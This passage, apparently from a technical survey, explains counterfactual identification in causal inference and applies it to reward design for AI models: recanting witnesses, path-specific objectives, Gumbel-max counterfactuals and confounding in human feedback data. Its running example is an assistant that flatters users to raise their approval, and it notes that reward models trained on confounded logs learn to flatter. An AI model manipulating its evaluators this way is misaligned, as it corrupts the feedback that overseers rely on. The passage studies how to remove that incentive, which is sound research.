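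Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with the AIDS drug AZT. In their simplified graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it must take its value under AZT when it harms the patient directly and its value without AZT when it leads to antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and can therefore take their value without AZT throughout.

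The proof starts with the two models above. For the graph where the action affects S, S affects Z, and both affect R, the counterfactual reward of praise is

Σ_{s, s′, z} P(R = 1 | do(S = s, Z = z)) P(Z = z | do(S = s′)) P(S(1) = s, S(0) = s′).

Experiments determine the first two factors. The last factor is a joint distribution over two worlds, which experiments cannot determine, as the two models show. Avin and colleagues then choose the other factors so that different joint distributions give different distributions of final outcomes. This proves non-identifiability for this small graph, which they call the kite.

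The result extends to larger graphs by moving the cuts towards the action, using two rules that leave the effect unchanged. First, if every arrow out of a variable is cut, the variable acts everywhere as it would under the default, so one can cut the arrows into it instead. Second, if every path through a cut arrow has another cut further upstream, the later cut is redundant. In the painkiller question, these rules move the cut from the arrow between painkillers and survival back to the arrow between AZT and headaches. In the antibiotics question, the cut cannot move past pneumonia, because only one of the two arrows leaving pneumonia is cut.

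If there is no recanting witness, only arrows that leave the action remain cut, so each variable appears in the formula only once, under a single setting of its direct causes. If the background variables are independent, the probability is a product of experimental terms. In the painkiller example, this product is the one-step formula with headaches in place of Z. If a cut gets stuck, the authors reopen all the cuts except one, merge the variables along each path, and get the kite again. The argument places no restriction on the functions in the model, but Avin and colleagues note that in linear models the effect is identifiable even with a recanting witness.

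The criterion also distinguishes two of the proposals from the previous section. In the second turn of the earlier conversation example, well-disposed users share their accounts, which improve the follow-up assessment. The path-specific objective creates no recanting witness, because the arrow it cuts, from the action to the attitude, starts at the action. The counterfactual reward function makes the attitude a recanting witness, because the real attitude determines whether the assistant gets the accounts and the default attitude is used only for scoring.

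Experiments cannot tell apart the two populations that gave different answers for one logged conversation, yet the counterfactual reward function differs between them. In both, the 20% of users who would be well disposed after a plain assessment approve of any follow-up. Users won over only by praise share their accounts and approve of 80% of follow-ups, and the rest approve of 50%. The counterfactual reward function therefore gives praise 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 78% in the first population and 0.2 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 79.2% in the second. The difference is small, but no amount of data would show which value is right. The path-specific objective is 60% in both populations.

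An operator could also avoid the recanting witness by blocking less of the agent's influence on users. Suppose that users react both to praise itself and to how sound the assessment is. If the operator cuts only the arrow from praise to attitude, users respond to the work they actually received but not to the flattery. Experiments identify the resulting counterfactual reward if the background variables are independent. However, the agent can still gain by changing the user's attitude through the content of its assessments, which may be welcome if the content is a patient explanation and unwelcome if it is misleading.

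### Why longer interactions usually fail

The criterion is most restrictive when agents act more than once, as they usually do. In the decision process of Farquhar and colleagues, each time-step t has a robust state S_t, a delicate state Z_t, an action A_t and a reward R_t. The action and both states can affect both states at the next step. The path-specific objective cuts all the arrows into the delicate state from earlier actions and robust states, to remove the agent's incentive to control it.

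After one step, this causes no difficulty. The first action affects S_1 and Z_1 separately, and neither affects the other, so the one-step formula gives the reward R_1 if the background variables are independent. At the second step, S_1 becomes a recanting witness for R_2:

- The path from A_0 to S_1 is open.
- The path from S_1 through S_2 to R_2 is open.
- The path from S_1 through Z_2 to R_2 contains a cut arrow.

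Suppose S_1 is the soundness of the assistant's first assessment. A follow-up that builds on this assessment will inherit its mistakes. The user will also remember whether the assessment was sound, which affects their attitude in the second turn. Under the objective, a user who remembers the plain assessment scores a follow-up built on the one written with praise. The two-model example has this structure, with Z as the user's attitude in the second turn.

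Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem's condition backwards, writing that identification fails when *no* such variable exists. Their conclusion about effects beyond a single time-step still follows from the 2005 theorem, and they correctly give S_1 as an example of the variable that causes the failure.

An evaluator who ignores earlier work would not always help. That would remove the arrow from S_1 to Z_2, but the assistant's next action usually depends on how the first turn went. If that action affects both the follow-up and the user's attitude, it becomes a recanting witness itself. An operator could instead restart the default at every turn and score only the reward that immediately follows. That stays within the one-step case, but it leaves out the action's effects on later turns.

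Experiments do settle the answer when the action fully determines the first assessment. Running each action once then reveals both of its values, so the joint distribution is known. The gridworld safe policy that always produced the same reward function was a similar case.

### What the identification algorithms decide

The recanting witness criterion guarantees an answer only when the background variables are independent. For cases with hidden common causes, researchers have written algorithms that take a causal graph and a counterfactual question and return either a formula or a failure. The useful ones are *complete*, meaning that if the algorithm fails, no other method could find a formula from the same graph and data.

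The algorithm in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* accepts whatever mix of logs and experiments the analyst has. For the assistant, it works roughly as follows.

1. Remove the nesting, as in the first line of the one-step derivation.
2. Add every variable that affects the answer, and write each one with its direct causes fixed. This gives Σ_{s, z} P(R(s, z) = 1, S(1) = s, Z(0) = z), where R(s, z) is the reward with soundness and attitude fixed.
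3. Put variables joined by double-headed arrows, directly or through one another, into the same group. The probability is a product with one factor for each group.
4. Fail if a group needs the same variable to have two different values. Otherwise the factor is the result of a possible experiment.
5. Check whether the available data determine that result, and fail if they don't.

In the original graph, S, Z and R each form their own group, so the method succeeds. If S and Z have a hidden common cause, they belong to the same group, and the method fails because that group needs A = 1 for S and A = 0 for Z. The population whose true counterfactual reward was 50% had this problem. The next table shows the results of applying the same steps to other changes in the graph, assuming the operator randomises the action.

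| Change to the assistant's graph | Is the counterfactual reward identifiable? | What the operator has to record besides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Attitude or soundness |
| Hidden cause of soundness and reward | Yes | Attitude |
| Hidden cause of attitude and reward | Yes | Soundness |
| Both of these hidden causes | No | – |
| Hidden cause of soundness and attitude | No | – |
| Soundness affects attitude | No | – |

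Some hidden confounding is harmless. For example, a user's general cheerfulness might affect both their attitude to the assistant and their readiness to click thumbs up. Comparing attitudes within the praised group would then give a wrong answer, but weighting the scores of sound and unsound plain assessments would still be correct because it doesn't use the attitude.

The final step of the algorithm matters when the operator has only logs. The earlier version of the assistant assessed plans plainly only for users who would stay neutral anyway, so in its logs 0% of users are well-disposed after a plain assessment. An analyst who put that figure into the one-step formula instead of the true 20% would get a counterfactual reward of 50%. If the graph had a double-headed arrow between the action and the attitude, the algorithm would reject the logs as a source for this factor, but a trial of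 plain assessment would supply it.

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, ask what an analyst could learn from *all* possible experiments. Their algorithm copies the graph for each world in the question, with the background variables shared between copies. It merges variables that must be equal across worlds and then looks for a group with conflicting values. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) describes software that runs this algorithm and its version for conditional questions.

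One of their completeness proofs uses two models that give the same experimental results but different counterfactual rewards. In both, U is a fair coin that affects S and Z. In the first model, S and Z both equal 1 exactly when A differs from U. In the second, both equal U regardless of A. In both models, S and Z are equal whatever action the experimenter chooses, and each is 1 half of the time. Fixing S or Z leaves the other a fair coin. But S under A = 1 and Z under A = 0 always differ in the first model and always match in the second. If users approve when either of these is 1, the counterfactual reward is 100% in the first model and 50% in the second.

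The simplest question on which the algorithm fails is how one variable would respond to two different values of its direct cause. Auditing a logged conversation requires answering this question about the user's attitude, so experiments cannot settle it even without confounding.

The operator may also want to know what share of the users whom the earlier assistant praised would have approved of a plain assessment. This counterfactual lets both the work and the attitude change. Shpitser and Pearl point out that when an action has only two values, logs and an experiment determine the answer whatever the graph looks like. The earlier assistant praised 80% of users, and 14% of all its conversations combined a plain assessment with a thumbs up. A trial shows that 76% of all users would approve of a plain assessment. The remaining 0.76 − 0.14 = 62% of all users must therefore be praised users who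 would have approved, which is 0.62/0.8 = 77.5% of those praised. If the assistant had chosen among three actions, the subtraction would leave two unknown rates, and the answer would depend on the graph.

*A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) uses observational data and allows for hidden variables. It replaces the action with several copies, one for each arrow leaving it. In an example taken from earlier work, smoking affects blood pressure through nicotine and the risk of a heart attack through other components of the smoke. A nicotine-free cigarette would switch off one copy and leave the other on. For the assistant, one copy would go to soundness and another to attitude. R(1, Z(0)) is then an ordinary intervention that sets the first copy to praise and the second to plain assessment. An operator who could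 set the copies separately would have data that ordinary experiments don't provide. Otherwise the copies are only a device for calculation, but they make it possible to reuse the standard rules for interventions.

Malinsky and colleagues also prove that their algorithm is complete for effects within a subgroup. They give a graph in which the average effect is identifiable but the effect within each level of a background characteristic is not. An operator might therefore know the average counterfactual reward of praise across all users without knowing it for new and returning users separately.

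The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that researchers must analyze counterfactuals to learn which ones experiments determine and what further assumptions the others need. The examples here partly support both sides. The 77.5% is as empirical as the logs and the trial it comes from. The 60% also uses data, but it is correct only if the graph correctly omits a hidden common cause of soundness and attitude, and the trial can't show that.

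### The causal hierarchy theorem

The algorithms assume a known graph. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues describes what is possible without one. It applies to acyclic structural causal models with a fixed, finite set of observed variables, each taking finitely many values.

In the theorem, the third layer *collapses* to the second for the true model if every model that has the same observed variables and agrees with it on all experimental probabilities also agrees with it on all counterfactual probabilities. Similarly, the second layer collapses to the first if every model that has the same observed variables and agrees with the true model on all observational probabilities also agrees with it on all experimental probabilities.

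The theorem states that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models with identical counterfactual probabilities as one, and represent each such class as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. The points where a collapse occurs have no volume in that space, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of collapse.

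Observational facts never determine all the experimental facts, whereas experimental facts do determine all the counterfactual ones in some exceptional models, such as those with no randomness.

The proof for the upper two layers alters the true model without changing the distribution of results in any experiment. It takes two background settings that lead to different outcomes under one of the actions and, with a small probability, swaps those outcomes. A similar swap turns model 1 of the assistant into model 2, by exchanging the plain-assessment results for u = 1 and u = 3.

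Ibeling and Icard give an example in which a small change in how users behave alters the counterfactual answer but no experimental result. Suppose half of all users approve whatever the assistant does, and half never approve. Now suppose a small share ε of all users is taken from each group, and one share approves only after praise while the other approves only after a plain assessment. Approval is still 50% in every experiment, but the share of users who approve only after praise has risen from zero to ε.

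A collapse would require experiments to settle every counterfactual question, so one unsettled question rules it out. Logs and a trial are enough to settle the 77.5%, which is a counterfactual, without any graph. But for the counterfactual reward of praise, even a complete set of experiments leaves both 50% and 60% possible without a graph.

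## Which further assumptions make the counterfactual computable?

An analyst who wants a single number for the counterfactual reward therefore has to make assumptions about how the same conversation would go under two incompatible actions. Some of these assumptions are much safer to make about a program than about a person.

### Independent noise across variables

The 60% figure depends on the assumption that the background variables behind soundness and attitude are independent. An experiment can check the part of this assumption that concerns one action at a time, as *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) explains. For the assistant, the experiment is a four-arm trial that sets both the action and the user's attitude. If praised users whom the experimenter makes neutral approve at a different rate from praised users who stay neutral by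 themselves, some hidden factor must affect both attitude and reward.

The rest of the assumption concerns both actions at once, and the four-arm trial can't check it. An example is the earlier population in which users who are well disposed anyway always get a sound assessment after praise. In that population, praised users who are neutral approve half the time, whether or not the experimenter made them neutral, so the trial would show no violation. Yet the one-step formula gives 60%, while the true counterfactual reward is 50%.

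Robins and colleagues constructed a medical example in reply to the argument that no realistic process could pass the one-action check and still violate the rest of the assumption. They describe two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in a population where some patients are more inclined than others to accept treatment. In the observational study, this inclination affects who takes ivermectin. In the randomised trial it can't, but it affects who accepts a second medicine, available only to trial participants, for the side effects. The inclination therefore doesn't confound ivermectin and eyesight in either study, but it links the drug a patient would choose in the observational study to the eyesight the patient would have in the trial.

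Researchers have argued about this assumption for years, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) divides them roughly into "skeptics" and "advocates" of models with independent noise. The main objection is that no experiment can enforce independence across worlds, so nobody can falsify the assumption. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees that no physical experiment can ensure it. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives another applied example where the assumption fails, even though the treatment affects no confounder of the later variables. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) derives testable implications for several related assumptions, but concludes that cross-world targets still need some form of cross-world independence.

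An operator can do better by measuring the trait that links the two worlds. In the population with a true figure of 50%, that trait might be how well users document their plans. An operator who knows it before the conversation can group users by it, apply the soundness-based formula to each group, and average the results to get the correct 50%. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) similarly writes cross-world averages as mixtures of ordinary experimental averages, indexed by a marker of susceptibility measured at baseline. The operator must still assume that the marker captures everything relevant.

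Independence is a reasonable assumption for the random numbers that an automated evaluator draws on its own server. It is doubtful for human evaluators, because a user's expertise and effort affect both the material the assistant works with and the user's reaction to the result.

### One variable's responses to two actions

Experiments alone don't identify the path-specific objective beyond one time-step. Farquhar and colleagues say that further assumptions "like counterfactual independence" would identify it, and that these assumptions can hold in simulated environments. If they mean independent noise across variables, they are wrong, because their models already require all background variables to be mutually independent. The models in which Avin and colleagues proved that a recanting witness prevents identification also require this.

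The missing quantity is the joint distribution of S(0) and S(1), the recanting witness's responses to the two actions. Independence between different noise variables doesn't determine this distribution, because a single noise variable produces both responses. In the two-model example, where the user's attitude copies the soundness of the assessment, two thirds of plain assessments and one third of praised ones are sound. The table shows three ways to pair the two responses.

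| Pairing | Sound after both actions | Only after plain assessment | Only after praise | After neither | Counterfactual reward of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Independent responses | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 8/9 |

"Counterfactual independence" could instead mean that S(0) and S(1) are independent of each other, as in the last row. This assumption identifies the counterfactual reward as 8/9, the same value the one-step formula gives. But it is an odd assumption for business plans. Some plans are easier to assess than others, so a sound plain assessment is evidence that a praised one would have been sound too.

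In a simulator, a programmer can make the responses independent by drawing a fresh random number for each action. The remark is then correct, but only because the programmer chose how the responses pair. That choice provides no evidence about how they pair for real users.

### Deterministic and re-runnable environments

If the action fully determines soundness, experiments are enough to identify the counterfactual reward. In the two-model example, if plain assessments were always sound and praised ones were never sound, a plain assessment would leave every user well disposed, and the counterfactual reward of praise would be 1. An experimenter can refute determinism by repeating an action and getting a different result.

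The counterfactual can also be computed despite noise if the operator can store the noise and reuse it. In a simulator, the operator can save the random numbers from a run with praise, run a plain assessment with the same numbers, and record both results. In 300 such pairs, model 1 would produce about 100 assessments that are sound only after praise, while model 2 would produce none. The operator can therefore estimate the joint distribution of the two results by counting pairs, which no ordinary experiment allows.

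Robins and colleagues mention a similar exception for people, the rare case where a valid cross-over trial can give the same subject both treatments. Such a trial would seldom work for the assistant, because a user who has read the praise can't return to their earlier state. An operator can, however, restore an automated evaluator to its earlier state.

Saving the seed of a random number generator isn't always enough to compute the counterfactual. If praise makes the program use one extra random number, every later number will serve a different purpose than it did in the run without praise. To prevent this, the programmer has to tie each number to a particular event, such as the user's mood on arrival. Even then, the programmer's code determines how a simulated user's reaction to one action is paired with the same user's reaction to the other. Re-running therefore gives the right answer when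 the evaluator is a program, but for a human evaluator the answer's accuracy depends on the untested assumption that the person's reactions are paired in the same way.

### Monotonicity

*Monotonicity* means that an action never moves a variable in the opposite direction from its average effect. In the two-model example, praise never raises S, so no assessment is sound only with praise. One third of praised assessments are sound, and all of these would also have been sound without praise. Another third would be sound only without praise, and the rest would not be sound either way. This is model 2, so the counterfactual reward is 5/6.

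The same kind of assumption gives a single answer in the earlier audit, where a user gave a thumbs up to an unsound assessment after being praised. If praise never makes a user less favorable, there is a 25% chance that the user would still have approved without it. The assumption rules out the other answer, 20%, which came from a population in which praise irritated 4% of users.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes monotonicity as plausible but untestable. An experiment can still contradict monotonicity in a stated direction, such as the assumption that praise never improves an assessment. If praise raises the share of sound assessments among restaurant plans, for example, it must have improved at least one assessment. But finding no group where this happens doesn't show that the assumption holds. In model 1,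 a trial would show soundness falling from two thirds to one third, even though praise improves the assessment in a third of conversations.

The assumption is doubtful for human attitudes, since some people dislike flattery. An operator who can re-run an automated evaluator does not need to make the assumption, because they can count the exceptions.

### Additive scoring

Avin and colleagues noted that the recanting witness problem does not arise in linear models. These models add the variables' contributions together, and the average of a sum depends only on the average of each part. Suppose users in the two-model example gave a score of 0.5, plus 0.25 for a sound assessment and 0.25 if they were well disposed. The counterfactual reward of praise would be 0.5 + 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.75, regardless of how S(0) and S(1) pair up.

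Additivity is easier to refute than the cross-world assumptions. An experimenter who can set soundness and attitude separately can check whether changing both raises the average score by the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Additivity fails for the thumbs up in the two-model example. Approval is 50% when the assessment is unsound and the user neutral, and either improvement alone raises it to 100%, so making both cannot raise it further.

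Real users would probably violate the additivity assumption too, because goodwill affects their approval more for a poor answer than for one they would have approved of anyway. A hand-written reward function that sums a term for quality and a term for tone is additive by construction, but a neural network trained to predict approval may not be.

### Recomputing one logged conversation

Additive scoring identifies the average, but an auditor of a single conversation also needs to know about its noise. Pearl's procedure has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. One record from the original example contains praise, an unsound assessment, a well-disposed user and a thumbs up. Suppose a number U_S determines soundness and an independent number U_Z determines attitude, both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each variable equals 1 when its number falls below the variable's probability of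 being 1 under the action taken.

1. **Infer the noise.** Half of praised assessments are sound, so an unsound one means that U_S was above 0.5. Praise leaves 80% of users well disposed, so U_Z was below 0.8. All values within these ranges are equally likely.
2. **Change the action.** For the counterfactual reward, the action becomes plain assessment where it affects attitude and stays as praise where it affects soundness.
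3. **Recompute the reward.** The assessment is still unsound. After a plain assessment the user is well disposed if U_Z is below 0.2, which is a quarter of the remaining range, so the chance of a thumbs up is 25%, as before.

We can also use the same noise to calculate the chance that the user would have approved of an actual plain assessment. For this question, the action changes in both places. A plain assessment is sound if U_S is below 0.7, which has a 40% chance given that U_S is above 0.5. The user withholds approval only if the assessment is unsound and they are neutral, so the chance of approval is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 55%.

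Using one number with a threshold for each action builds in monotonicity. This idea can be extended in many ways to variables with more than two values. Oberst and Sontag consider four outcomes with probabilities 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the logged action and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the alternative. The logged outcome was number 2. If the outcomes are stacked along a line from 0 to 1, a single uniform random number can select the outcome under each action. The alternative action would have led to outcome 3 if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders reproduce all the experimental probabilities.

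Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*, which says that the outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of i. The factor is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 can replace outcome 2. For a variable with two values, stability implies monotonicity.

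Their *Gumbel-max model* satisfies this condition and also produces a definite probability. It gives each outcome j a random number g_j from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long right tail, and selects

outcome = argmax_j (log p_j + g_j),

where p_j is the probability of outcome j under the action taken. To infer the noise, a program draws many sets of g and keeps those in which the logged outcome wins. It then puts the new probabilities into the formula with the same g. In the example, outcome 2 stays with a probability of about 77% and changes to outcome 4 with a probability of about 23%.

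Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't distinguish the Gumbel-max model from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) shows that the model can also give odd answers. In the paper's toy case, the system moved to state 1 when it could also have moved to state 0 or state 2, each with a probability of 30%. From a different starting point, state 2 has an ordinary probability of 60%, but the model raises this to 65%, even though the only new evidence is that state 2 did not occur when it could have. The paper adds an assumption that such an outcome can't become more likely, which returns the answer to 60%. With neither this assumption nor stability, any answer from 0% to 100% fits the data.

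Checking the average counterfactual return doesn't help to choose between the models. Oberst and Sontag prove that in every causal model that fits the experiments, the counterfactual returns of logged episodes average out to the new policy's ordinary expected return. A model can therefore match this average even if it is wrong about every individual episode.

More data doesn't determine the exact counterfactual return either. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) computed the range of returns that a better policy might have earned in a logged grid-world episode, assuming stability and their extra condition. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 episodes, the range ran on average from 183 to 398. A million episodes narrowed it to between 241 and 389, and knowing the probabilities exactly would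 narrow it only to between 249 and 387.

The procedure can still be useful for choosing which records to read. Oberst and Sontag tested it on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, with a treatment policy learned from data that omitted glucose levels. Standard evaluation methods rated the policy better than the physicians' when it was much worse, and the counterfactual average was just as optimistic. But the method also identified the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would have lived under the policy. The full record of one such patient showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. An auditor of user feedback could similarly look for conversations that probably would not have received their thumbs up had the reward process been left untouched, and read them before changing any rewards.

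### Invertible mechanisms

When a variable is a continuous score, its noise can sometimes be recovered exactly. A mechanism is *invertible* if, for given direct causes, each value of the variable corresponds to exactly one value of its noise. The first and last of the three steps then each yield a single value.

Invertibility alone isn't enough to make the counterfactual computable. Suppose a plain assessment scores 70 + 10N, where N is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After praise, the score could be 50 + 10N or 50 − 10N, and scores would have the same distribution in every experiment. But if a praised assessment scored 60, the first formula implies that N was 1 and a plain assessment would have scored 80, while the second implies that N was −1 and a plain assessment would have scored 60.

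Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, work out which further assumptions are needed. They call two models *exogenously isomorphic* if a one-to-one relabelling of each noise variable's values turns one model into the other. Such models agree on every counterfactual, so an analyst doesn't have to discover what the noise really is. The two formulas for praise are not exogenously isomorphic, because the relabelling that makes them match after praise (N to −N) would make them differ after plain assessment.

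Chen and Du prove that observational data identify every counterfactual, even with a recanting witness, under the following conditions:

- the analyst knows the causal order of the variables
- the noise variables are independent of one another
- every combination of values has positive probability density
- each variable always rises with its noise, or always falls with it, whatever its direct causes.

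For a single score, the last condition means that a case keeps its rank. The assessment scoring 60 is better than 84% of praised assessments, so its plain version would have been better than 84% of plain ones. That puts the plain version's score at 80.

No ordinary experiment can check whether ranks stay the same, because that requires both scores for the same case. This is doubtful for human evaluators in particular, because the users who most appreciate a candid assessment may also most dislike flattery. The theorem also covers only continuous variables, so it doesn't apply to thumbs-up ratings. It suits automated evaluators that return a numerical score, though an operator who can re-run such an evaluator could observe both scores directly.

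### When the log stops being informative

In a long episode, the counterfactual history can move so far from the logged one that the log no longer provides evidence about it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, for sequential problems where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that, at some step, the states that could come next in the counterfactual history are all states that could not have come next in the log. They proved that the Gumbel-max model then gives each of these states its ordinary probability, because the log provides no evidence about the random numbers attached to them.

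For example, suppose a user shares their accounts after being praised, and the assistant has them in every later state in the log. Without the praise, the user would have kept the accounts private. From that point on, a Gumbel-max analysis of this user's conversation gives the same forecast as it would for any user in the same state.

Kazemi and colleagues propose considering only counterfactual histories that can return within k steps to a point where the log is still informative. In one grid-world log, the agent fell into a dangerous square at step 3. Changing its actions improved the result only once k reached 7, which allowed the agent to get to the goal. In a simulated epidemic, the best correction was to vaccinate the only infected person at the start. That option became available only when the researchers dropped the return requirement, so the log had no bearing on what would have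 followed.

Later work shows that the loss of information is partly a product of the Gumbel-max model. Lally and colleagues derived the range of answers across all compatible causal models. Let p be the probability that the logged action had of producing the logged outcome, and q the ordinary probability of the counterfactual outcome. When the possible next states don't overlap, neither stability nor their extra assumption imposes any restriction, and the counterfactual probability lies between

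max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, q/p).

If q is 50% and the logged outcome had a 90% chance of occurring, the range is 44% to 56%. If the logged outcome had only a 30% chance, the range is 0% to 100%. The Gumbel-max model gives 50% in both cases. The analyst may learn a great deal about the noise in an episode from a surprising outcome, but doesn't know what this implies for a different history. Their 2026 follow-up extends these ranges to probabilities estimated from data, which widens them further.

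## How does hidden confounding distort human feedback?

Methods that assume monotonicity, independent noise or something similar all start from known experimental results, such as how often praise leaves a user well disposed. An operator who has only logs may not know even those results. An unrecorded trait or mood can affect what users ask, which replies they get and how they score those replies. The logs then mix the effect of a reply with differences between the users who received different replies.

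### Lenient and strict users

Suppose half of an assistant's users are lenient and approve of 90% of replies, while the other half are strict and approve of 30%. What the reply contains makes no difference to either group. Lenient users tend to write warm messages, and the assistant tends to answer warmth with flattery, so 80% of lenient users get a flattering reply but only 20% of strict users do. The logs then show:

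P(R = 1 | flattery) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

P(R = 1 | plain reply) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

If the operator assigned replies at random, each kind of reply would go to the same mix of users and earn 60% approval. The counterfactual reward of flattery is also 60%, because flattery doesn't change these users. An analyst who attributed any of the 36-point gap to influence on the evaluator would be wrong, and a model trained to predict approval from the logs would learn to flatter.

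Confounding can also hide real influence. Suppose half of users are strict and half are lenient, and the assistant flatters 80% of the strict users and 20% of the lenient ones. Flattery raises strict users' approval from 30% to 50%, while lenient users approve 90% of the time either way. In the logs, approval is 58% after flattery and 78% after plain replies, so an auditor looking for manipulation could conclude that flattery lowers approval by 20 points. If flattery were assigned at random, it would raise approval from 60% to 70%.

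Evidence supports each link in this pattern, though no single dataset supports them all. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tested whether people's demographic traits predict the topics they raise with language models. About 11% of the tested associations were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, people over 55 asked more often about travel and elections than people under 25, and less often about job searches.

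Topics in turn affect replies. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits and other matters to the end of real conversations and compared the advice that three models gave. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and topic was the best predictor of the advice. But the average difference between the most distinct demographic groups never exceeded $571, so age or gender is probably a weak confounder of this kind of reply. A user's leniency could be a stronger one if it shows in their tone, but the study did not measure leniency.

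Raters' traits also affect their scores. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Participants chose their own topics, so some of the difference by age may come from what each age group asked.

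The confounding is more direct when people choose what to read. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) give an example in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*. People who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on their ratings may fail to unlearn hate speech.

Lin and colleagues also tested how distorted scores affect training. They fitted a reward model to ratings of short texts about the Hong Kong protests, with the sign of every rating reversed. A language model trained on that reward model alone got significantly worse, but one trained with a method that combined the same reward model with correct ratings from randomly assigned readers did not. Reversing every rating is a much harsher distortion than a hidden trait would usually cause, so the test is weak evidence of how much damage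 to expect in ordinary logs.

Users also differ in whether they give feedback at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying a reply. In their model, a user copies a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to act. A copying rate of 36% could therefore mean that 90% of users liked the reply and 40% of those copied it, or that 60% liked it and 60% of those copied it. Their method estimates who is satisfied and who is inclined to act, and its training objective is unbiased if those estimates are correct. They tested it by simulating copying on datasets of explicit ratings, so they could check the results against known preferences, which an operator with real logs can't do.

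### When the user's goal affects the prompt

Many preference datasets contain comparisons instead of approval rates. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse such data as a causal problem. The treatment is a prompt together with two replies, and the outcome is a label showing which reply the user preferred. To predict preferences for new prompts and replies, a reward model needs consistency and overlap, which here apply to whole combinations of prompt and replies. It also needs data without hidden confounding, meaning that nothing unrecorded affects both which prompt and replies a user sees and how the user judges them.

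Text data cannot satisfy strict overlap because few long prompts occur twice. A reward model can generalise only if preferences depend on a limited set of features and the data cover the relevant combinations of those features.

Even when all three assumptions hold, comparisons identify only differences in reward. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(user prefers y to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

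An analyst could add a different constant to each prompt's rewards without changing any predicted choice, because the predictions depend only on the difference between the two replies' rewards. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 imply that users choose the higher-reward reply 73% of the time, and so do rewards of 12 and 11. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) add in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that real preferences can be cyclic, in which case no reward function of this form reproduces them.

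Comparing two replies to the same prompt leaves out any constant added to both rewards. This helps in the lenient/strict example, because a lenient user raises both scores equally and leniency cancels out. But comparisons can't recover the 60% approval rate, and they are insufficient when the assistant's first reply influences the user's next message, because the assistant's total reward then includes the missing constant for a prompt it helped bring about. They may also miss some influence on the evaluator, since praise in one reply can make the user better disposed towards both.

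A trait that changes *which* reply the user prefers does not cancel. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this using conversations from a dataset whose prompts were meant to test either helpfulness or harmlessness. Each simulated user judged replies by one of these two objectives. The researchers controlled how often a user's objective matched the type of prompt. This makes the objective a confounder, because it affects both the prompt and the label.

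They compared three architectures. The basic one received the user's objective as an additional input. The second processed every prompt and reply with shared layers, but had a separate output for each objective. The third also trained the shared layers adversarially, so that another network could not infer the objective from them. The adversarial training was meant to stop the model from confusing a harmlessness prompt with a user who cares about harmlessness.

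The important test is accuracy on mismatched cases, such as when a user who cares about helpfulness asks a question from the harmlessness set. When objective and prompt type always matched in training, this accuracy was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. A 95% match would leave 500 mismatched cases in 10,000 training comparisons, but a perfect match leaves none, so the data don't show how such a user would choose.

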